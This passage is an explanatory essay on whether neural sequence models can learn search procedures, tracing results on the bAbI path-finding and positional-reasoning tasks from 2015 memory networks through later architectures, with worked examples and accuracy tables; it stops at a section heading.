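# Can neural sequence models learn to search without a built-in search procedure?

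## The claim, the two tasks and the terms

A neural sequence model is a neural network that reads a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts an answer or the next token. In computer science, search means finding a route from a start to a goal by examining alternatives when the right next step is not clear from the current position. Chess programs and route planners search because programmers wrote a search procedure for them. It is much less obvious whether a sequence model can learn such a procedure from examples alone.

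In 2015, Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook AI Research released bAbI, a set of twenty small question-answering tasks, in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* and tried several learning methods on them. Their best model failed two of the tasks, positional reasoning and path finding, even with 10,000 training examples. They wrote that such tasks "require a general search algorithm to be built into the inference procedure".

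The full sentence is more tentative than the quotation, because "it seems" comes before the quoted words. Weston and colleagues offer little support for the claim beyond the failure itself. The sentence is also broader, because a parenthesis extends the suggestion to more advanced forms of induction and deduction, for which they had not yet built any tasks. They add that all the approaches they tried lack such an algorithm. Their passing explanation of why some models failed is therefore also a prediction about a large class of reasoning problems.

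### The two tasks

A program generates every bAbI story, along with its questions and answers, by simulating a small world of a few people, rooms and objects, described with a vocabulary of about 150 words. The training data also mark the supporting facts, which are the sentences each answer depends on.

In one path-finding story the kitchen lies north of the hallway and the den lies east of it. Elsewhere the bathroom is west of the bedroom, and the office is south of the bedroom. The question is how to go from the den to the kitchen, and the answer is "west, north". With north at the top, the story looks like this:

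```
kitchen              bathroom --- bedroom
   |                                 |
hallway --- den                   office
```

The drawing is a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) and the links between them (edges). Each room is a vertex and each sentence supplies an edge. Edges can have a direction, like one-way streets, but these can be walked both ways. If the den is east of the hallway, a walker goes west from the den to reach the hallway. Only the two edges on the left are needed to answer the question. The order of the steps in the answer also matters. Adding up the offsets shows that the kitchen is one step west and one step north of the den, but only the route through the hallway, the room in between, shows that west comes first.

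Positional reasoning is about coloured shapes. In one story, a triangle is to the right of a blue square and a red square is on top of the blue square. The task is to say whether the red square is to the left of the triangle. It is, because "on top of" here means directly on top, with no shift to the side, since the task uses a five-by-five grid with set distances and angles, according to *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024). Lee, He and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning in Vector Space*, point out another difference between the tasks. In path finding, two steps north make "north, north", whereas in positional reasoning an object below something that is below a square is just "below" the square.

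It is unclear whether positional reasoning is a search problem. Weston and colleagues write that path finding "effectively involves a search problem", but say only that positional reasoning tests spatial reasoning. Positional reasoning does require finding a chain of sentences that links the two shapes, so it could involve search too. Lee and colleagues proposed a different diagnosis of why models fail at both tasks. In most bAbI tasks, a single kind of relation forms the chain (an apple belongs to Mary, Mary belongs to the garden). In path finding and positional reasoning, north–south and east–west relations, or their equivalents, form separate chains within the same story. If that is the obstacle, the failing models lacked a way to keep the two axes apart, and their failure had little to do with search. Low accuracy alone is not enough to tell which diagnosis is correct.

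### Searching a graph

The den has one exit and the hallway offers one way onward, so there is no wrong turn to take. A sample that Peng, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Neural Network-based Reasoning*, print from the same task is more interesting:

```
           kitchen    bathroom
              |          |
hallway --- office --- garden --- bedroom
```

Suppose you want to get from the office to the bathroom. Breadth-first search first lists every place one step from the office (hallway, kitchen, garden). The bathroom is not among them, so the search lists every new place one step further out (bedroom, bathroom), finds the bathroom, and stops. Because it checks all the places at one distance before moving further out, the first route it finds is always a shortest one.

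Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying another. From the office it might go west to the hallway, hit a dead end, return, try the kitchen, return again, and then go east to the garden and north to the bathroom. Returning to an earlier choice after a branch fails is called backtracking. Depth-first search keeps track of less than breadth-first search, only the current route and the places it has already visited, but the route it finds may be longer than necessary.

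Both procedures work on graphs of any size and routes of any length, whether or not the graph resembles one seen before. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) defines search formally. For an input *x*, a search passes through states *s*₁, *s*₂, and so on. Each step is chosen based on the current state and produces the next one, and the search halts at the first *s*ₖ that satisfies a stopping condition, *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1. Both the steps and their number *k* depend on the input. A fixed sequence of two operations, for example, is not a search in this sense, even if both operations are complicated.

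A fixed recipe of two operations is enough for bAbI's path-finding questions, because every route in the data has two steps. Lee and colleagues could therefore pick each answer from just twelve pairs of directions, leaving out routes that double back. A model can also find a sentence that names the start and a sentence that names the goal, both mentioning the same third room, and read off the directions. This rule works for any two-step question but not for three-step ones. It is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training data without doing the intended computation.

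The task demands little search, and the amount can be measured. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) grades problems by look-ahead, which is how many steps from the start a model must examine to know which first step is right. It is the length of the correct route or of the longest wrong branch leaving the start, whichever is smaller. The look-ahead from the office to the bathroom is one, because the hallway and the kitchen lead nowhere. The public task generator, *bAbI tasks*, a rewrite of the original code, has settings for longer routes and for decoys (rooms off the route), but the route length plus the number of decoys may not exceed five. Since a wrong branch consists of decoys, the look-ahead can never exceed two.

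That makes path finding an odd basis for a claim about general search, and success on it would not prove much either. *StepGame* (2022), which introduced a harder spatial benchmark, cites an observation by Palm, Paquet and Winther that models need only a single reasoning step to solve any of the bAbI tasks. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), a thesis, reports that most of the test samples for these two tasks also appear in the training data.

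### The networks

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and after each one updates its hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers that has to hold everything the network retains of the story. Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014), in *Memory Networks*, considered this memory too small and too poorly compartmentalized to hold facts accurately. The LSTM, one of the methods in the 2015 comparison, is a recurrent network with extra cells that preserve information for longer.

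Memory networks were their remedy. A memory network stores each sentence in a slot of its own and answers in hops, each of which retrieves a sentence. In the basic version a learned function *s* scores every stored sentence *m*ᵢ against the question *x*, and the network takes the best match. It then scores the sentences again, this time against the question and the first find together:

*o*₁ = argmaxᵢ *s*(*x*, *m*ᵢ)

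*o*₂ = argmaxᵢ *s*([*x*, *m*ₒ₁], *m*ᵢ)

When asked where the milk is, the network first retrieves the sentence in which Joe leaves the milk, then the one in which Joe travels to the office, and answers "office". The retrieval is greedy, so the network cannot backtrack to correct a first hop that lands on the edge between office and hallway in the drawing above. A later variant, *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015), also makes several hops, but it weighs all the stored sentences at each hop instead of picking one. It also learns from answers alone, without marked supporting facts.

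*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. A transformer processes its input tokens together, without recurrence, through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's vector using a weighted mixture of the vectors for other tokens. Most language models in use today are transformers.

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one prediction. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass allows a fixed number of consecutive operations, however hard the question. To produce text, a language model makes a prediction, appends it to the input and runs again. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps".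 Writing these steps is useful because it gives the model more forward passes before its final answer, and each pass can use what the earlier ones wrote.

### Where the search happens

With these parts in hand, the phrase "built into the inference procedure" turns out to have more than one reading.

People can program the search into or around the network, which is built-in search. Weston and colleagues presumably had this in mind, since a memory network makes inferences by retrieving sentences at answering time, and a programmer could replace its greedy retrieval with something better. They had a small piece of evidence for it. One of their baselines, a structured support vector machine (an older, non-neural kind of classifier), exhaustively examined combinations of up to three supporting facts, after some pruning. It also failed path finding, but less badly than any of the memory networks,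 and Weston and colleagues attributed this to its non-greedy search. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) provides stronger evidence. In its system, the language model GPT-3 turns the story into logical facts and a logic program works out the answer. Accuracy on path finding was 100 per cent, against 21.0 and 28.7 per cent for two ways of prompting GPT-3 on its own. Built-in search is therefore sufficient for the task, but one working system cannot establish the claim that it is necessary.

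In written search, a model searches in the tokens it outputs before its answer, including the dead ends and the backtracking. The surrounding code only feeds each token back in and does not choose which branch to try next. A chain of thought that contains only the correct route does not count as written search. In the worst case, as Saparov and colleagues observe, a model writing such a chain has to search within a forward pass to avoid a wrong turn. If written search works, the 2015 claim reduces to the weaker claim that a model needs room to write. The models of 2015 had no such room because they had to answer immediately in a word or two. Room to write is hardly a search algorithm, though one could call it a feature of the inference procedure.

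Internal search happens in a network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, with no intermediate text. For instance, a transformer might hold for each vertex a set of the vertices reachable from it and enlarge those sets from layer to layer. If training alone can produce this, it is the clearest counterexample to the claim, because nobody built in a search and the model wrote no intermediate steps. However, Nwadike and colleagues argue that a single pass of fixed depth cannot perform a search that needs an unlimited number of steps. Internal search in one pass could then work only on graphs up to some size, and a defender of the 2015 claim might reasonably say that this is not what "general" means.

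### Representing, learning and doing

For both written and internal search, we need to distinguish between what a network could compute, what it learns to compute, and what finished systems do in practice.

Expressivity concerns what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training ever finds that setting. Mathematical proofs and hand-set weights both provide direct evidence about it. If a proof shows that a network cannot perform a task, more training data will not help, though changing the architecture or letting the network write intermediate steps might. A proof that a network can perform a task does not show that it can be trained to do so. Saparov and colleagues make this point about transformers with chain of thought, which they note can in theory simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer.

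Learnability concerns whether training on data finds weights that perform the computation. Controlled training is the natural way to test this, because researchers generate the problems themselves and can remove the shortcuts. Failures are hard to interpret, since too little data, too few parameters and an unsuitable architecture can all produce the same low accuracy. A network that scores well may still have learned a rule like the one about the shared third room instead of searching. Testing it on longer routes and inspecting what its layers compute both help to expose such a rule.

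Outsiders mostly cannot examine the training data of deployed language models. Tests on planning problems show how well these systems perform at scale, which is often what people want to know. But a correct plan alone does not show whether the search ran in a tool the model called, in its text or in its activations, or whether the model recalled a similar problem without searching.

The 2015 experiments are the second kind of evidence. Particular models, trained on a particular amount of data, did not learn two tasks. Weston and colleagues drew a conclusion from this about what the tasks require, and that conclusion would have to hold for every network and every training set.

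## The first experiments: memory networks on path finding and positional reasoning

The memory network that failed these two tasks first retrieves two sentences, *m*ₒ₁ and *m*ₒ₂, in greedy hops. It then ranks every word in the vocabulary as a possible answer, given the question *x* and those two sentences. Weston and colleagues write this last step as one more maximization:

*r* = argmax over words *w* of *s*ᵣ([*x*, *m*ₒ₁, *m*ₒ₂], *w*)

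The function *s*ᵣ, which scores candidate words, has the same form as the function *s* that scores sentences during retrieval:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = Φ(*x*)ᵀ *U*ᵀ *U* Φ(*y*)

The function Φ counts the words in its input and ignores their order, a representation called a bag of words. *U* is a matrix of learned weights that turns the counts into a shorter vector. The score is the dot product of two such vectors, so it is high when training has given the words of *x* and the words of *y* similar vectors. A word has different weights depending on whether it comes from the question, a retrieved sentence or the candidate being scored.

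Because the training data label the supporting facts, the network gets feedback on each hop as well as on the final answer. At test time it has only the story and the question.

This design cannot handle path finding because it outputs a single word and every path-finding answer has two. Weston and colleagues listed this and other expected failures, and proposed three extensions, none of which lets the network undo a retrieval. The first allows a variable number of hops. The network keeps retrieving sentences until it selects a special stop entry or reaches a limit of ten hops. A stop word similarly ends each answer, so answers can have several words. The second extension adds n-grams, here runs of up to three words, to the features, which preserves some word order. The third makes the matching nonlinear by passing each side of the comparison through a small two-layer network, *E*(*x*) =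 tanh(*W* tanh(*U*Φ(*x*))), before taking the dot product.

### The results

Each method trained on 1,000 questions per task and was tested on another 1,000, with a pass mark of 95 per cent. Weston and colleagues call both the pass mark and the number of training examples arbitrary. The LSTM and a simple n-gram classifier learned from answers alone, while the other methods also had the supporting facts. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

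| Method | Positional reasoning | Path finding | Mean of all 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram classifier | 46 | 0 | 34 |
| LSTM | 51 | 8 | 49 |
| Structured SVM | 61 | 49 | 79 |
| Original memory network | 54 | 0 | 75 |
| With variable hops | 46 | 9 | 79 |
| With variable hops and n-grams | 49 | 3 | 83 |
| With variable hops and nonlinear matching | 57 | 15 | 87 |
| With all three extensions | 65 | 36 | 93 |
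| The same, trained on all 20 tasks together | 72 | 19 | 92 |

Positional reasoning has yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Path finding has twelve possible answers, so guessing would score about 8% if they were equally common. By that standard, the LSTM learned nothing useful about either task. The two zeros in the path-finding column are even less informative, because the methods that scored them could output only one word.

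Accuracy on path finding rises from 9 per cent with variable hops alone to 36 per cent with all three extensions. Both versions retrieve sentences just as greedily and differ only in how they encode and match them, so at least part of the original failure had nothing to do with search. Training on all twenty tasks together helped positional reasoning but hurt path finding, which is a little odd if one missing algorithm explains both failures.

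The structured SVM's result is evidence for the other side. It scored 49 per cent on path finding, 13 percentage points above the best memory network. Weston and colleagues attributed this lead to its exhaustive search over sets of sentences.

The search may have helped the SVM, but the SVM differed in other ways too. It had a feature for every pair of words across two sentences, and it used grammatical information from outside language tools. Exhaustive scoring also wasn't an advantage on every task. On the task with three supporting facts, the SVM scored 17 per cent and the fully extended memory network scored 100. Weston and colleagues presumed that ranking so many combinations introduced more mistakes. The comparison doesn't include a memory network changed only by adding an exhaustive search over sentences, which would have isolated the effect of the search.

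### One question by hand

Working through a question shows where the difficulty lies. The story about the den and the kitchen has four sentences:

```
1  The kitchen is north of the hallway.
2  The bathroom is west of the bedroom.
3  The den is east of the hallway.
4  The office is south of the bedroom.
```

Suppose the trained scoring function only counts shared room names. The question, how to go from the den to the kitchen, shares one name with sentence 1, one with sentence 3, and none with the others. If the network picks sentence 3 first, the second hop compares the remaining sentences with both the question and sentence 3, which adds "hallway". Sentence 1 shares two names with them (kitchen and hallway) and the other sentences share none, so the network picks sentence 1. If it had picked sentence 1 first, it would have picked sentence 3 second. A greedy method always finds the right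 sentences here because each endpoint occurs in only one sentence.

The network still has to produce "west, north" from "east" and "north". Sentence 3 puts the den east of the hallway, but the walker is leaving the den, so the network has to reverse "east" to "west". Sentence 1 puts the kitchen north of the hallway, and the walker is going to the kitchen, so "north" stays the same. In general, the network has to reverse the first direction if its sentence mentions the start first, and the second direction if its sentence mentions the goal last. It then has to output the two steps in walking order. This small calculation is the hard part of the question, and it involves no alternatives to explore.

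Other stories are less kind. Lee and colleagues print one with five sentences, which describe this map:

```
            hallway
              |
            bedroom
              |
            office --- bathroom
              |
kitchen --- garden
```

The question is how to go from the garden to the bedroom, and the answer is "north, north". Two sentences mention the garden, one linking it to the kitchen and the other to the office. At the first hop the network scores each sentence against the question alone, but choosing correctly between these two requires a third sentence, which places the office south of the bedroom. Starting from the bedroom has the same problem, because the bedroom also has two neighbours. If the network goes to the kitchen first, it reaches a dead end and cannot undo the choice. A method that scores pairs of sentences would have only ten pairs to consider, and only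 one of them links the garden to the bedroom through a shared room.

The greedy method therefore loses some accuracy, and how much depends on how often the start room has more than one neighbour. *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* reports that stories in the 10,000-example release typically have two sentences for the route and three decoys, so the start room can easily have a neighbour that is off the route. In four sample questions from such stories, printed in that paper and by Lee and colleagues and Peng and colleagues, the start room appears in one, three, two and two sentences. Choosing at random among those sentences would give the right first edge 58 per cent of the time on average. Four questions are far too few for an estimate, but they suggest the problem was common.

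The variable-hops network could in principle retrieve a third sentence after retrieving a wrong one. But the marked supporting facts show only correct retrievals, so its training presumably contained no examples of recovering from a mistake.

### What the simpler networks could not express

The equations show that most of the memory networks in the table would have failed path finding even with perfect retrieval. The versions without n-grams, for example, represent text as a bag of words, so "How do you go from den to kitchen?" and "How do you go from kitchen to den?" have the same representation, although the right answers are "west, north" and "south, east". The same is true of "The den is east of the hallway" and "The hallway is east of the den".

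One can work out how well such a network could do at best. If the route bends, the words leave eight possible answers (two orders, with two directions on each axis). If it is straight, they leave two. Four of the twelve possible routes are straight, so if all twelve are equally common and the sentences are equally likely to be phrased either way round, the best possible accuracy is

⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × ⅛ = ¼

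The network with variable hops and nonlinear matching reached 15 per cent against this ceiling of 25.

N-grams remove the ambiguity, because "den is east" and "from den to" preserve the order. Without nonlinear matching, however, a different obstacle remains. The score of each answer word is then a sum of one contribution from the question and one from the retrieved sentences. Consider two stories. In story A the den is east of the hallway and the kitchen is north of it, and in story B the two rooms have swapped places. The correct first steps are:

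| | From den to kitchen | From kitchen to den |
|---|---|---|
| Story A | west | south |
| Story B | south | west |

Let *q*₁ be the amount by which the question "from den to kitchen" favours "west" over "south", and *q*₂ the corresponding amount for "from kitchen to den". Let *a* and *b* be the amounts for the sentences of stories A and B. Story A requires *q*₁ + *a* > 0 and *q*₂ + *a* < 0, so *q*₁ must be larger than *q*₂. Story B requires *q*₁ + *b* < 0 and *q*₂ + *b* > 0, so *q*₁ must be smaller than *q*₂. No setting of the weights can satisfy both conditions.

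Weston and colleagues noticed a limitation of this kind in hindsight, though for yes-or-no questions. They write that a linear score cannot model the match between a question, a supporting fact and an answer, because that requires a three-way interaction. Positional reasoning consists of yes-or-no questions, so this limitation applies to it directly.

These failures come from limited expressivity, so neither more data nor a better search over sentences would have fixed them. Only the network with all three extensions avoids both limits, so the argument that a search algorithm is missing depends almost entirely on that one model.

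### Ten thousand examples

The fully extended network failed four tasks when trained on 1,000 examples. It needed 5,000 examples to pass the task of listing what a person is carrying, and 10,000 to pass the task of counting those objects. It still failed the other two, positional reasoning and path finding. The remark about a general search algorithm is based on this result.

"Cannot be solved even with 10000 examples" means only that accuracy stayed below 95 per cent. Weston and colleagues do not give the figures, but Peng and colleagues list them as 75.4 per cent for positional reasoning and 68.1 per cent for path finding. Peng and colleagues' figures for 1,000 examples match those of the fully extended network, so the figures for 10,000 presumably belong to it as well. With ten times the data, the error rate on path finding halved from 64 to 32 per cent, and on positional reasoning it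 fell from 35 to about 25 per cent.

Two points are too few to show how accuracy would change with more data. It might have passed 95 per cent with a million examples, or it might have levelled off at 70. Counting had also failed at 1,000 examples, even though Weston and colleagues described a procedure for it that a memory network ought to be able to carry out (add the times someone picks up an object and subtract the times they drop one). They concluded that the architecture lacked something needed for path finding. That may be correct, but the learning curves alone cannot show whether the task needs more data or a different network.

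Memorisation could also explain the rise on path finding. *StepGame* reports that 80.2 per cent of the path-finding test questions, together with the sentences needed to answer them, also occur in the 10,000-example training set. By a rough count, there are only 5,760 possible combinations of question and supporting sentences: 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways to choose a start, a middle and a goal from six rooms, times twelve routes, times four ways to phrase the two sentences. Ten thousand random draws would cover about 82 per cent of them, close to the measured overlap, whereas 1,000 would cover only about 16 per cent.

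At the larger size, a network could look up most of the answers once it had the right two sentences, without a general rule for reversing and combining directions. But having seen a route before would not help it find the relevant sentences in a new story. If the network had memorized most combinations but still guessed at its first hop, we would expect an accuracy of around 60 or 70 per cent. The 68.1 per cent is therefore compatible with Weston and colleagues' claim that greedy retrieval held the network back, and on path finding it may be better evidence for that claim than the comparison with the SVM.

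The claim is much weaker for positional reasoning. The sample in their paper has three sentences, but *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* describes the stories in the released data as having only two, followed by eight questions. The two sentences relate three objects, and a network that retrieves both has all the information it needs, with no irrelevant sentences to avoid or wrong branches to abandon. The lack of a search over sentences can hardly explain why accuracy was only 75.4 per cent. The limited variety of the data plausibly contributed, since 10,000 questions at eight per story come from only about 1,250 stories.

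### Many relations instead of search

Lee and colleagues blamed the separate north–south and east–west relations, and they built a system to match. It uses tensor product representations, a method that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990 for storing structured information in vectors. To record that a filler *f* occupies a role *r*, one takes the outer product *fr*ᵀ, which is a matrix, and adds up the matrices for all such pairs:

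*M* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*r*ᵢᵀ

If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying *M* by a role vector returns exactly the filler bound to it.

For most bAbI tasks, Lee and colleagues need only one relation, belonging. If the football belongs to Mary and Mary is in the garden, the matrices *fm*ᵀ and *mg*ᵀ represent the two facts. Multiplying them gives *f*(*m*ᵀ*m*)*g*ᵀ = *fg*ᵀ, because *m* has length one, and this product represents the inference that the football is in the garden.

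In path finding each room is a vector and each direction is an invertible matrix, with *N* = *S*⁻¹ and *E* = *W*⁻¹. In the story about the den, the system gives the hallway a random vector *h*. The kitchen is then *k* = *Nh* and the den is *d* = *Eh*. To find the route from the den to the kitchen, one looks for a pair of directions *X* such that *k* = *Xd*:

*k* = *Nh* = *NE*⁻¹*d* = *NWd*

Matrices act from right to left, so *NW* means west first and then north. Reversing a direction, which required care when working by hand, is now a matrix inverse. Unlike offsets on a map, matrices generally give different results when multiplied in different orders, so the product also reflects the order of the steps.

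Positional reasoning needs different matrices because repeated directions do not accumulate. Lee and colleagues use matrices that have the same effect whether applied once or twice (*B*² = *B*, for instance) and give each of the four relations its own section of the vector. Suppose a triangle is to the right of a blue square and a red square is above the blue square. The triangle's vector differs from the blue square's only in the "right" section, and the red square's differs only in the "above" section. Comparing the "right" sections of the triangle's and red square's vectors shows that the triangle is to the right of the red square, so the red square is to the triangle's left.

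The system answered every question in both tasks correctly. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016) later derived the system's methods from a more general theory that maps inference in predicate logic onto operations on such representations.

The result is a weaker test of the two diagnoses than it looks, though, because people designed the matrices and the inference steps, and a parser translated the sentences with complete accuracy. The system did not use the answers in the training data to adjust any parameters. Its success shows that vectors and matrices can represent the two tasks, but not what a network would learn from examples.

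The system also performs a kind of search. When neither room in a sentence has a vector yet, the program puts the sentence in a queue and returns to it later. In the garden story it places the bedroom first, then the office, the bathroom, the garden and the kitchen, which covers the entire map. It can then try every pair of directions and keep the one that fits best. Lee and colleagues present their system as a way to handle multiple relations, but it also replaces greedy retrieval with an exhaustive procedure, so we cannot tell which of the two changes mattered.

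The other bAbI tasks do not settle the matter either. The fully extended memory network scored 100 per cent on questions such as what lies north of the bedroom, so compass words alone were not the problem. Those stories never mix the two axes, which fits the diagnosis of Lee and colleagues. But each question also depends on a single sentence, so the network does not need to chain facts together. A better experiment would vary one thing at a time. Path-finding stories laid out along a single line, with decoys, would still allow false starts but would have only one pair of opposite directions. Stories with both axes in which each endpoint appears only once would keep the relations separate and remove the false starts. Neither group reports running either version.

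Later evidence from a very different system, the language model GPT-4, suggests that retrieval is the harder part when chains are long. *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* reports that on StepGame, whose chains have up to ten links, GPT-4 had more trouble assembling the chain from shuffled sentences than combining the directions once it had the chain. In bAbI the chain has only two links, so the relative difficulty of the two steps could easily be different.

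The 2015 data support a much narrower diagnosis than the one Weston and colleagues offered. Greedy retrieval probably reduced the best memory network's accuracy substantially on path finding, but there is little sign that it did so on positional reasoning. Even on path finding, improving accuracy does not necessarily require a general search algorithm, because a five-sentence story has only ten pairs of sentences and a network can compare them all in parallel. In *Recurrent Relational Networks*, Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) needed only a single reasoning step, consisting of one round of such comparisons, though they could not rule out that their network was exploiting superficial correlations in the data.

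## Later architectures on the same two tasks

Within a few years, several neural networks passed both tasks without the general search algorithm that Weston and colleagues had called for. The new designs changed how a network encodes sentences, what it can store and how long it computes before answering.

### Weighing sentences instead of picking them

*End-To-End Memory Networks*, of which Weston was a co-author, replaced the greedy choice at each hop with a weighted average. The network turns each stored sentence into two vectors, *m*ᵢ for matching and *c*ᵢ for content, and the question into a vector *u*. One hop then computes

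*p*ᵢ = softmax(*u*ᵀ*m*ᵢ)

*o* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

and adds *o* to *u*. The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. After three hops, a final matrix converts *u* into a score for each possible answer.

Weighting helps with false starts. In the story where the garden adjoins both the kitchen and the office, the first hop can put half its weight on the sentence about each room, and the second can look for a sentence that links either room to the bedroom. This is a little like breadth-first search, because the network keeps both candidates. It does not count as built-in search, though, because nobody programmed the network to explore and its designers fixed the number of hops in advance.

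Published results for this network appear to conflict. Peng and colleagues report 33.4 per cent accuracy on path finding with 10,000 examples. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) reports an error of 2.3 per cent, or 97.7 per cent accuracy.

The 2.3 per cent error and the 33.4 per cent accuracy are both correct, but they belong to different networks in the end-to-end paper. Its appendix gives an error of 66.6 per cent, or 33.4 per cent accuracy, for a basic version of the network. The 2.3 comes from a larger network that also applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, after each hop. The data, the number of hops and the choice of run don't explain the gap. The end-to-end team used version 1.1 of the bAbI data and three hops as standard, and they trained each network ten times and kept the run with the lowest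 training error. Henaff and colleagues copied the 2.3 from that appendix, although they ran their own experiments on version 1.2 of the data. The end-to-end team took the ReLU idea from the Neural Reasoner of Peng and colleagues, who had quoted an earlier draft of the end-to-end paper.

Why would so small a change matter so much? Answering the den question by hand took three operations: finding the two relevant sentences, putting them in walking order, and reversing a direction whenever its sentence names the two rooms in walking order. Suppose a network manages the first two and guesses at the third. It then has the right axis for each step but not the right direction along it. That leaves two candidates on a straight route and four on a bent one. If all twelve routes are equally common, its expected accuracy is

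⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × ¼ = ⅓

Three versions of the network without the ReLU, trained separately on path finding with slightly different techniques, scored 33.3, 33.4 and 33.5 per cent.

The bag-of-words results fit the same account. Under the same assumptions, a network that ignores word order can score at most 25 per cent on path finding, and the end-to-end network with bag-of-words input scored 24.6. To get that close to the maximum, it must have been finding the right pair of sentences nearly every time. This evidence is indirect, since nobody looked inside these networks to check, but it suggests that weighted hops had already solved the retrieval problem and that the reversal was the remaining difficulty.

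Reversal is awkward for a network that mostly adds things up. Take the question of how to go from the den to the kitchen, with the kitchen north of the hallway, and vary only the other sentence:

| Sentence | First step |
|---|---|
| The den is east of the hallway | west |
| The hallway is east of the den | east |
| The den is west of the hallway | east |
| The hallway is west of the den | west |

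For given attention weights, each word in the sentence adds a fixed amount to the score of each answer, depending on the word and its position. The score for "west" minus the score for "east" is therefore one amount for the order of the rooms plus another for the direction word. As in the 2015 networks without nonlinear matching, no choice of amounts can get every row right. The attention weights are themselves nonlinear, so a network could in principle solve the problem by handling the two room orders in different hops, but training apparently did not find that solution. A ReLU makes the problem easy, because the network can then respond to a particular combination of room order and direction.

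### The same network with a different training signal

The Neural Reasoner encodes the question and each sentence (each "fact") with a recurrent network, producing a question vector *q* and fact vectors *f*ₖ. In each reasoning layer, a small feedforward network combines the question with one fact at a time and produces an updated question for each fact:

*q*ₖ = *g*(*q*, *f*ₖ)

A pooling step merges these into one vector, for instance by taking the largest value at each position. The result goes to the next layer, which repeats the process with the same facts, and after two or three layers a classifier picks the answer. Each layer processes all the facts in parallel and in the same way. The program around the network keeps no list of places to visit and cannot return to an earlier choice, so this is not built-in search either.

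Peng and colleagues also gave the network a second job during training. From the vectors for the question and the facts, a decoder had to reconstruct the original sentences, and training minimized a weighted sum of the reconstruction error and the error on the answers. The effect on accuracy with 10,000 examples was large:

| Reasoning layers / depth of the network *g* | Positional, answers only | Positional, with reconstruction | Path finding, answers only | Path finding, with reconstruction |
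|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1 | 72.1 | 93.8 | 52.2 | 57.0 |
| 2 / 2 | 69.3 | 97.9 | 54.2 | 87.0 |
| 3 / 3 | 59.7 | 99.1 | 51.7 | 98.4 |

The decoder is not used in answering, so the two networks in the bottom row, which scored 51.7 and 98.4 per cent on path finding, have the same inference procedure and differ only in their weights. Nothing needed to be built into that procedure to raise the score. The deep network could already represent a solution, but the answers alone were too weak a signal for training to find it. Peng and colleagues similarly conjecture that a label from at most twelve classes gives too little supervision to learn good sentence vectors.

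Depth mattered too, since the shallowest network gained only five points on path finding from the extra training. The amount of data also mattered. With 1,000 examples, every version scored between 11 and 19 per cent on path finding, well below the 36 per cent of the best 2015 memory network, whose training data marked the supporting facts.

### Memories that the network can rewrite

Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, introduced the differentiable neural computer. Memory networks store the sentences and then only read them. The differentiable neural computer also writes. A recurrent network, the controller, works with a memory matrix *M*, each row of which is a storage location. To read, it takes a weighted sum of the rows. To write, it uses weights *w*, an erase vector *e* and a new vector *v*, and changes each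 row *i* as follows, multiplying *e* and the row element by element:

*M*[*i*] ← *M*[*i*](1 − *w*[*i*]*e*) + *w*[*i*]*v*

The controller can set its weights by looking for rows that resemble a key, following the order in which it wrote earlier rows (forwards or backwards), or picking out unused rows for new material. A programmer implementing a search would want roughly these facilities, and could keep the list of places still to visit in some rows and the map in others. But Graves and colleagues supplied only the storage, so the network had to learn any procedure for using it during training.

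A single network, trained on all twenty bAbI tasks together and fed the stories one word at a time, reached 96.1 per cent on path finding and 88.0 per cent on positional reasoning in its best run.

The recurrent entity network of Henaff and colleagues has a simpler memory, with twenty cells in the bAbI experiments. Each cell *j* has a key *w*ⱼ, which stays fixed once training ends, and a content *h*ⱼ, which changes as the network reads. When a sentence with vector *s* arrives, a gate determines how strongly each cell responds:

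*g*ⱼ = σ(*s*ᵀ*h*ⱼ + *s*ᵀ*w*ⱼ)

σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and a gate opens when the sentence matches either the cell's key or its current content. The network computes candidate content from the cell, its key and the sentence, adds it to *h*ⱼ in proportion to *g*ⱼ, and rescales the result to length one. The cells never exchange information.

None of these updates uses the question. The network reads the whole story before it receives the question, then makes one weighted lookup over the cells and answers. It cannot search for a route from the den to the kitchen while it reads, because it has neither endpoint yet. Its accuracy was still 97.7 per cent on path finding and 99.5 per cent on positional reasoning.

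It could do this simply, by keeping a cell for each room. Suppose one cell has the office as its key and opens for every sentence that mentions the office. After the garden story, that cell holds two facts, that the garden is south of the office and the bedroom is north of it. Those are the only facts needed to get from the garden to the bedroom, and one lookup for a cell that matches both rooms retrieves them together. Every two-step route has a middle room, so a cell for each room would cover them all. This mechanism is only a guess, because Henaff and colleagues did not inspect a network trained on path finding. They did inspect one trained on a task about objects and people, and its cells for objects and people held the correct locations.

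Their experiments also tested the effect of word order. The standard entity network preserves word order with learned weights for each position in the sentence. Replacing these weights with a plain bag of words, while keeping the same memory and update rule, reduced accuracy on path finding from 97.7 to 26.0 per cent, once again close to the 25 per cent ceiling.

### Repeating a layer until the answer is ready

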